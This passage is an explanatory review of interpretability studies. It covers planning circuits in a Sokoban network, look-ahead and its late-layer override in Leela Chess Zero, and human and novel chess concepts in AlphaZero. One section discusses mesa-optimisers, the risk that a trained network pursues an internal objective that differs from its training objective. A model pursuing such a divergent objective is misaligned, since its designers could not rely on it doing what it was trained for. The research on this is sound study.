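Like the lamp agent's signal, the Sokoban network's plans weaken with distance. On a 40-by-40 version of the level with the misleading branch, the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares and the agent fails. If fading causes the failure, strengthening the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state should help. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these kernels by 1.2, the network solved the level. It also solved zigzag courses of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop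 and could no longer backtrack, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

This is good evidence that fading causes the failures, but weaker evidence about the extension kernels specifically, because the researchers strengthened many other kernels too. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels did not work as well.

If the first route to connect suppresses its rivals, the network should also choose a longer route over a shorter one when the longer one has a head start. To test this, the researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and filled in most of each route in the network's hidden state. When two squares were missing from each, the network chose the longer route, which reached the target with the higher activation. It chose the shorter route when three squares were missing from the longer one and two from the shorter. A short route normally connects first, so the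 network appears to prefer short routes although it does not compare lengths. The test used only one level, but the result would be hard to explain if the network did compare lengths.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more networks from different seeds. In each, an automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent movements, as well as similar extension kernels. Most of the networks had the expected competition between directions. The automatic labels are rough, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent against the manual labels on the original network. This replication covers the structures more than the causal tests, and all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game.

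In the original network, the competition appeared early in training. The researchers tracked it by averaging the kernel weights that connect each direction's channel to itself (self) and to those of other directions (cross):

( self − cross ) / ( |self| + |cross| )

This measure rose from −1 to 1 within about 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the training run. The transition looks sudden partly because the formula gives exactly 1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small both are. The weights kept growing for much longer.

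### Part of a transition model

Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the extension kernels as part of a transition model, the component of a planning program that predicts what each action will do. Their argument has three steps. The "box right" kernels shift activations one square to the right, just as a push to the right moves a box. The negative numbers at walls exclude pushes that the game doesn't allow. The network applies these rules to moves that the agent has not yet made. The kernels and the edits at walls support all three steps well, at least for the route of a single box.

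A complete transition model would predict the whole board after a push, including which squares are now free for other boxes and whether the agent can still get where it needs to go. The extension kernels trace where one box would go, but nobody has shown that they update the rest of the board. The lamp room's kernels also encode that a step east leads one square east, so if this is enough for a partial transition model, a very simple network can have one.

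The researchers also cite the way the network deletes moves from its plan once the agent has made them. This evidence is less convincing because the deletion happens when a new picture of the board arrives, so the network could do it without having predicted anything. The phrase "part of a learned transition model" is therefore justified, but a claim that the network has a complete one would not be.

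### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimiser. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is also an optimiser. Behaviour can't show whether a network is a mesa-optimiser, because a system can achieve a result without searching for ways to do it, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle. The concept matters for safety because a mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

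FAR AI, the research group behind this work on Sokoban, called the network a mesa-optimizer before anyone had examined its kernels. The group's announcement of the earlier study, *Pacing outside the box*, presented the network as a clear-cut example, mainly because it plays better with more time. A commenter questioned whether the network uses that time to search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues again call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their conference slides on the later work. To be a mesa-optimizer, the network must represent alternative plans and choose between them by an explicit objective.

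There is now fairly good evidence that the network considers alternative plans. In the level with two equally good routes, it represents both plans at once and has a mechanism for deciding between them, neither of which the 2024 study had found. But this is search on a small scale, since the slides define search as considering "many plans" and the examples contain two routes, or one route that replaces another after it fails.

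The network also chooses between the routes by letting the stronger one suppress the weaker. Strength is a poor measure of a route's quality because it depends on how soon the route connects and which kernels extended it. This is why a route of 13 squares could beat one of 7.

An explicit objective is the hardest requirement to meet. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels work like a value function, because they combine positive and negative information along a route and determine which route survives. The slides call this only "sort of a value function". In a typical planner, one part proposes plans and another scores them. Here the same activations do both, and no one has found a separate component that could score any plan it was given. The aim of connecting boxes to targets seems to be built into the kernels that start, extend and stop the routes. On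 a strict reading of the definition, that is not an explicit objective. But a strict reading may exclude too much, because Hubinger and colleagues count people as optimisers, and it is doubtful that a brain contains an explicit objective either.

A loose reading has the opposite problem and includes too much. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier project from the same line of research, in which a recurrent network learned from solved mazes to mark the path between two points. The network apparently spreads positive values from the two ends and negative values from the dead ends. At a junction, it waits until all but one branch has been filled in. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" but adds that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable ones. The Sokoban network does considerably more, because it has to handle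 several boxes and pushes it cannot undo, but its goals are still limited to getting boxes onto targets.

Asking how much optimisation a network does may be more useful than asking whether it is an optimiser. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes this view and expects networks to combine fragments of search with many learned shortcuts. It predicted that maze-solving networks would not apply one clean procedure repeatedly, but said that the argument would need rethinking for architectures with more recurrence. The Sokoban network does apply the same kernels repeatedly, but this doesn't refute the prediction because the network is recurrent. It also relies on shortcuts, such as its preference for straight lines.

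On balance, the network searches in a limited way, and whether it is a mesa-optimiser depends on whether the strength of a route counts as an objective. Even if it does, the network is a mild case of what worries Hubinger and colleagues, a learned objective that differs from the training objective. Training penalised every step, but the path channels contain no term for route length, and this difference rarely changes what the agent does. Hubinger and colleagues also leave open whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent objective, and whether search is enough for it to do so.

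### What the kernels leave unexplained

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Something other than the known mechanisms must influence these choices, and the 21 unlabelled channels could be the source.

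The extension kernels are less regular than the account suggests. The researchers found a clear pattern of shifting by one square when they averaged over many kernels, but most of the individual kernels they plotted between "box down" channels did not show it. An average can describe what a group of kernels does together, but the role of the kernels that don't fit the pattern is unknown.

The slides suggest the network as a test case for automating this kind of research. Du and Chung (2026) tried something similar in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them the earlier probe findings of Bush and colleagues. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. They were better at decoding the plan than at editing it or explaining how it develops, and they did not discover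 that the network builds its routes from both ends.

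## Look-ahead in a chess network and how later layers override it

The Sokoban network's plans are fairly easy to follow because the network is small and applies the same kernels repeatedly. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine that its developers built to win games rather than to be studied, is harder to understand. Three studies have found signs of look-ahead in one of its networks. The most recent also found thousands of positions in which the winning move ranks first in an earlier layer but not in the final output.

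### The network and the search around it

Leela normally combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, one part of the network, the policy head, gives each legal move a probability P. Another part, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search explores possible continuations, and at each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the highest score:

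Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

N is the number of times the search has tried a move, Q is the average value it has found after that move, and c grows slowly with the number of visits. The search therefore favours moves with a high average value and, among moves it has hardly tried, those the network gives a high probability. The engine then plays the most visited move.

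The shares of visits also serve as the policy's training target:

loss = − Σ_a [ N(a) / Σ_b N(b) ] · log P(a)

The network in these studies was trained to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, whereas the Sokoban agent learned only from the rewards of its game. This makes look-ahead inside the network less surprising, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also predict the search results well.

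With the search running, Leela looks ahead by design, so its play reveals little about what the network does alone. Researchers switch the search off, give the network one position and take its move probabilities after a single pass. Any look-ahead then has to happen within that pass. The network still plays well without search. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

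The network is a transformer with about 100 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, as a language model does with pieces of words, and keeps a vector of 768 activations for each square. In each layer, 24 attention heads first pass information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much one receives from the other. Unlike a convolution, attention can connect opposite corners of the board in one step. A feed-forward step then processes each square separately. After the last layer, the policy head computes each move's logit from only the vectors for the piece's starting and target squares.

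### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that Leela stores future moves on the squares those moves involve. To test this, they needed positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the third move is the second by the player solving the puzzle.

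The researchers discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because otherwise they couldn't know which line to look for. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. Before filtering, the figure was 47 per cent.

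Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept variants that pushed Leela's probability for the original best move below 10 per cent but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for it, then chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The difference between the two boards should then matter mainly to computations that the weak network lacks. Those computations need not be look-ahead, because Leela is more than 200 times as large and may have learned subtle rules of thumb that the weak network did not.

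### The square of the third move

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the drop in the log-odds of the correct move, log( p / (1 − p) ). In the early layers, the altered square mattered most because nothing else differed. In the late layers, the first move's target square mattered most because the policy head computes the answer from it. In the middle layers, the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares outside these three groups averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37.

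The square the opponent moves to had no comparable effect when it differed from the target square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation.

Information on the third move's target square has to reach the first move's target square to influence the decision. One head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), seems to carry some of it. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of the head's 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights was the one that passes information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The result isolates one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, but the effect is large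 only in a minority of puzzles.

A further experiment affected more puzzles. Leela has heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move takes a rook to h4, for example, the rook heads could compute what a rook there would attack. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and cut the information leaving that move's target square, except to the move's starting square. In puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Making the same cut in heads for other pieces, or at a random square in the same heads, had little effect. Of all their experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the network uses the consequences of a future move.

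They also trained a probe modelled on the attention score in L12H12. It takes the activations h at the first move's target square, t₁, and compares them with those at every square *y*:

p( t₃ = y | t₁ ) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + b )

Here t₃ is the third move's target square, and U, V and b are learned. After layer 12, the probe identified t₃ with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network, so most of the probe's accuracy must come from Leela's training rather than from the probe itself. This control can't show which computation produced the information. The puzzles were also selected to have a predictable third move.

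All of these effects are weaker in the 17 per cent of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. In these puzzles, removing the other 4,095 entries in L12H12 does more damage than removing the special one. The account of this head therefore applies mainly to sacrifices and recaptures.

### One sacrifice, layer by layer

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn, and the rook then mates on h4. Patching shows the sequence described above, in which the altered square, h6, matters first, then the rook's destination, h4, and finally g6.

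Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, followed the same puzzle with the logit lens. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so the standard lens doesn't work. They instead set the output of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling and took the resulting move probabilities:

| Read after | Knight to g6 (solution) | Rook to c4 | Queen check on g8 | Pawn to h4 |
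|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 40.0% | 6.9% |
| Layer 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Layer 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Layer 9 | 14.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 35.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Layer 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Layer 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 17.7% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 70.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

At first the most probable move is a check, and then it is a rook move that attacks the black queen. The sacrifice, which is the solution, takes a narrow lead after layer 9. Its lead grows in layers 11 and 12, roughly where the patching effect shifts from the third move's square to the first's. L12H12 can't explain the whole rise, because the sacrifice already has a probability of 35 per cent before that head acts. In layer 13 a quiet pawn move becomes more probable, and the sacrifice temporarily loses more than a third of its probability.

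To check whether such readings are meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from different layers play one another. Their ratings rose from 351 for the input to 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The readings clearly contain information about good moves, although some of the late jump may occur because earlier layers store that information in a form the lens decodes poorly.

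### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move did better on the trained network than on a random one, but its accuracy was low. Seven moves, four of them by the solver, seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

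The results vary greatly with the type of line. Cruz suggests that L12H12 responds most strongly when a piece moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the next move is to a different square. The head appears to respond to this pattern whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance. The head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. A mechanism tuned to exchanges on one square could equally be sophisticated pattern matching, and Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish this from true planning.

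Jenner and colleagues examined one line per puzzle and left open whether Leela compares several. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. The network therefore represents something about how both lines continue, and both influence its choice. This does not show that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Anything that makes one of the two leading moves less likely will make the other more likely, even if the network evaluates each independently. As with the Sokoban network, nobody has found a separate value for each line.

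### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so the look-ahead and the output were bound to agree. Sandmann and colleagues applied similar filters to puzzles in which the correct first move has the highest probability after some earlier layer but not in the output. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. They also required Leela to find the rest of the line when given the first move.

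In one example, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. The capture's probability falls from 88.3 per cent after layer 12 to 30.6 per cent after layer 13 and 5.8 per cent in the output, where the most likely move is a queen retreat to c8, at 37.0 per cent. This is typical of forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and in 68.3 per cent the network instead chooses a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

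An earlier layer may favour the right move for a bad reason. After layer 0 in this example, four queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability. The winning capture leads, but the network seems simply to favour captures at this stage. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. In 85.9 per cent of the puzzles suitable for this test, patching that square had a larger effect than 95 per cent of patches to random squares. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, removing the one entry in L12H12 cut the winning move's remaining probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

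These results show that look-ahead still operates, but not that it made the solution the top move in the first place. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led after layer 13. When they removed the L12H12 entry, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed the other 4,095 entries instead. When they also removed the corresponding entry in a head in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4 per cent. These are lower bounds, since the information may take other paths. So there is good evidence that in many forgotten puzzles the network finds the solution by look-ahead and then drops it. In the rest, a rule of thumb may have found the move.

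In the original position of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the solver an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent in solved puzzles. When it is given the positions that follow each move as input, it rates the one after the correct move above the one after the chosen move in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. These results do not establish that the network recognises a win in the original position and then plays a different move.

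### Steering against caution

The quiet replacements suggested that late layers favour safe chess. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, whose programmers wrote explicit formulas for such things as king safety and threats. For a score c and layer ℓ, they computed the average change that the layer's preferred moves would bring:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [ c(position after m) − c(current position) ]

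Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move *m* in the lens reading after layer ℓ. Over 10,000 positions from games played by computers, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while the weight on creating threats fell.

This is a correlation, so they tested it by steering the network. They calculated which change in the activations would make the final output give more weight to the opponent's threats, averaged it over ordinary positions and all 64 squares, and subtracted the resulting vector after layer 13. They chose the score, layer and strength on 10,000 general puzzles, then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that appeared in both sets. The network now solved 71.7 per cent of them.

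On the general puzzles, steering made the network solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved, which raised its success rate from about 88.6 to 92.5 per cent. Steering with random vectors had much less effect. The gain is partly due to the choice of test, because sacrifices and forcing moves are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions. A network that plays less cautiously should therefore do better on puzzles, but might well do worse over a whole game.

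The steering also does more than restore forgotten solutions. In the general set, it solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 per cent of the puzzles whose solution had never led after any layer. These figures imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles were of the second kind. The steering may make forcing moves more attractive whether or not look-ahead has found them. Sandmann and colleagues checked a version of this objection. Scores that pick out captures, checks and sacrifices well tended to steer better, but the score for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than expected from that relationship. The evidence that caution contributes to the override is therefore fairly strong, but the 71.7 per cent doesn't measure how many solutions the network had computed and then rejected.

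### What the training target would have been

Leela learns to imitate a search rather than to solve puzzles. If the search itself avoided these sacrifices, Leela would be copying it correctly by avoiding them too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this possibility by running the original training search on every puzzle.

| Probability or share of visits for the correct move | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
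|---|---|---|
| After layer 13, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Final output, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Training target, mean | 93.1% | 95.3% |

The search visited the correct move most often in 99.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The training target would therefore have favoured the solution had these positions come up, so the fault lies in how the network generalises. The policy after layer 13 matches the target better than the final output does in 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 per cent of solved ones. Some of this contrast follows from how the researchers defined the two sets. The ratings also show that the last layer makes the network a much stronger player. A preference for cautious moves that is right in most games would reduce the average training loss even if it fails in rare tactical positions.

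In actual play, the search corrects most of these errors, but this takes extra computation. When the engine can examine only eight positions, it finds 53.7 per cent of the forgotten solutions using the final policy and 75.3 per cent using the policy from layer 13. With 800 positions, it finds 97.8 and 98.6 per cent.

### Why finding the algorithm is not enough

Look-ahead is only one of many contributions to Leela's output. Jenner and colleagues showed that it matters in a selected set of positions, but other computations could still outweigh it elsewhere. Predicting Leela's moves from look-ahead alone would give the wrong answer in thousands of forgotten puzzles. An account of a mechanism can predict behaviour only if it also covers the computations that compete with it. A wrong move is also poor evidence that the network hasn't computed the right one.

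Both studies used sharp tactical positions with a single winning line, so it is unknown how much Leela relies on look-ahead in quiet positions, or how often later layers override it there in favor of safer moves. Forgotten puzzles also occur in Leela networks of other sizes, but the causal tests all used one network. These networks share a training method and a family of designs, so the override might depend on either.

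Researchers have not explained how the network's weights produce the override. It seems to happen very late, since 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward step remains to change the answer. Nobody has identified the units in that step that lower the sacrifice's logit, or shown that they respond to danger rather than to something that usually accompanies it. The Stockfish scores are human formulas that the network may not use in any form. The look-ahead has not been explained from the weights either. Researchers know some of the squares and heads involved, but not how the weights compute that a rook on h4 will give mate.

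## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero and new ones taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, the program Leela is modelled on, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. If its network contains human ideas such as king safety, it learned them without seeing a human game. One team looked for such ideas in the network. A second team, with several of the same members, then looked for ideas that people don't yet have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

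### A probe for every layer and checkpoint

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) define a concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. "Bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as how freely the pieces can move, are graded scores. The researchers took many of the concepts from the formulas in Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves.

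The network has 20 blocks of convolutional layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. For every concept, every block and many copies of the network saved during training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to as many as 100,000 positions from recorded human games:

minimise mean[ ( w · z + b − c )² ] + λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the block's activations and c is the concept's value. The second term pushes most of the weights in w to zero, so the probe relies on only a small share of the activations. The researchers then scored each probe on 30,000 other positions:

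r² = 1 − Σ( c − ĉ )² / Σ( c − c̄ )²

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to the untrained network.

### What the network learned, and when

Many concepts were hard to decode until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, after which the decoding scores rose quickly. In the trained network, these scores typically rise over the first ten blocks and then level off. Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, which combines many simpler measures, could be decoded with an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks.

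Some concepts behave differently. An opponent's threat of checkmate on the next move becomes easier to decode all the way through the network. Stockfish's score for threats is easiest to decode in an early block and much harder later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, are never decodable to a useful degree.

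The researchers also tried to predict the network's value estimate from the concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh( w · c + b )

When c contained only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values given in chess books. When it contained six of Stockfish's scores, material and space had a measurable weight after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had one only after 8,000 steps, and gained most of their weight from 32,000 onwards.

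Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar view before seeing the other results, by studying games between copies of the network from different stages of training. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the copy from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. He thought the next copy, from step 64,000, was better mainly at judging king safety.

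### Openings compared with human history

Chess players' choice of opening moves has changed over the centuries, and McGrath and colleagues compared that history with how AlphaZero's choices changed during training. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy, in bits. If the entropy is H bits, the first move is as unpredictable as a choice among 2^H equally likely moves.

| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
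|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |

Human players first favoured one opening move, pawn to e4, and slowly added others, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 legal opening moves and narrowed them down. Most of this narrowing happened between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, around when many concepts became decodable. The comparison is loose because the human records come from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner, when it moved at random.

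Separate training runs of AlphaZero also sometimes reached different conclusions. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, experts now consider two of Black's third moves about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one of them, the Berlin defence, a probability of around 90 per cent. The other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred the other move. A researcher who had studied only one of these networks might have wrongly concluded that its preferred move was better, when the preference was an accident of training.

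### Limits of the probes

In the longer 2021 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues explain that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies a concept. This is hard to test because chess concepts are linked. For example, if an enemy piece attacks a queen that shields its own king, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so an experimenter can't change one concept without changing the other.

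The researchers found such mismatches in the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore these captures because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own assessment, which takes the capture into account.

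The probe's capacity is a second difficulty. A powerful probe might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network, but a sparse one can miss information that is there. If a channel marks a capturable queen on whichever square it stands, a sparse probe may cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger. Its score will then be below 1 even though the network contains all the information. This may be why probes scored poorly on pawn concepts, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece. There is also no r² threshold above which a concept definitely counts as present.

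Finally, the probes show that AlphaZero's activations correlate with human concepts, but not that the network uses those concepts. McGrath and colleagues considered editing the activations but warned that this might push the network far outside its normal range. Sandmann and colleagues later found some causal evidence in Leela through steering experiments, but no comparable experiment supports most of the concepts decoded from AlphaZero.

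Human concepts may also be easier to find in some parts of a network than in others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They decoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They say the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". The accuracies don't establish this, because the deeper layers may have discarded human concepts after using them, or may store them in a nonlinear form.

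### Searching for concepts nobody has named

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues therefore searched for concepts without using human labels. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A concept that explains such a disagreement is probably one the network learned late.

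For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v that separates them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior line. The method reverses the inequality for plans that avoid something. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version must rule it out, for instance by requiring a minimum gap. The problem is convex, so a standard program can find the smallest vector that meets the constraints without getting stuck on a worse one.

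Suppose a layer had only two activations. After the first move, the first activation is 2 higher in the preferred line than in the inferior one, and the second is 1 lower. After the next move, they are higher by 1 and 0.5. With a minimum gap of 1, the smallest solution is v = (1, 0), so the concept consists of the first activation alone. In the real network, v has thousands of numbers, and a single position isn't enough to determine them. The researchers added inferior lines that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident.

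Schut and colleagues focused on two late layers because of a comparison between AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. They passed 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In one of the layers, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human play. This evidence is weak by itself, because a direction in a layer's activations need not correspond to any idea about chess.

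### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or fitted only a single position, so the researchers tested whether each could help another network learn. They collected prototypes, other positions where the same vector separates the preferred line from an inferior one. The student network was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network's first choice on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

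Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, so some of the improvement may not come from learning a specific concept.

The second filter measures novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from k directions typical of human games (u^H) and again from k directions typical of AlphaZero's games (u^A):

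novelty = min_β ‖ v − Σ β_i u_i^H ‖² − min_γ ‖ v − Σ γ_i u_i^A ‖²

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better reconstruction for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors left by the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors remained. These concepts are "novel" only in a narrow sense, since a grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get a chance to play it.

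### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never received a name or description of any concept.

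| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the first accounts for 5 of the 11 additional solutions. Scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.3. If it were 0.3, the gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the true error may be larger.

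In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, tempting Black to drive it away with the h-pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without that advance, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

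### A new concept or practice

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what these two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which is true of much good chess. The players may have learned something equally broad, such as to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet one. The researchers mention this possibility but think it is less likely with elite players, who search for unusual ideas anyway. Still, a player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising answers knows to look for another in the next puzzle.

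A control group could have separated the explanations. Some players would have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then taken the same final test, just as some of the student networks trained on random positions. This could have been done without more grandmasters, because the four studied different concepts and each could also have tried puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If they improved just as much on those puzzles, the gain would come from general practice.

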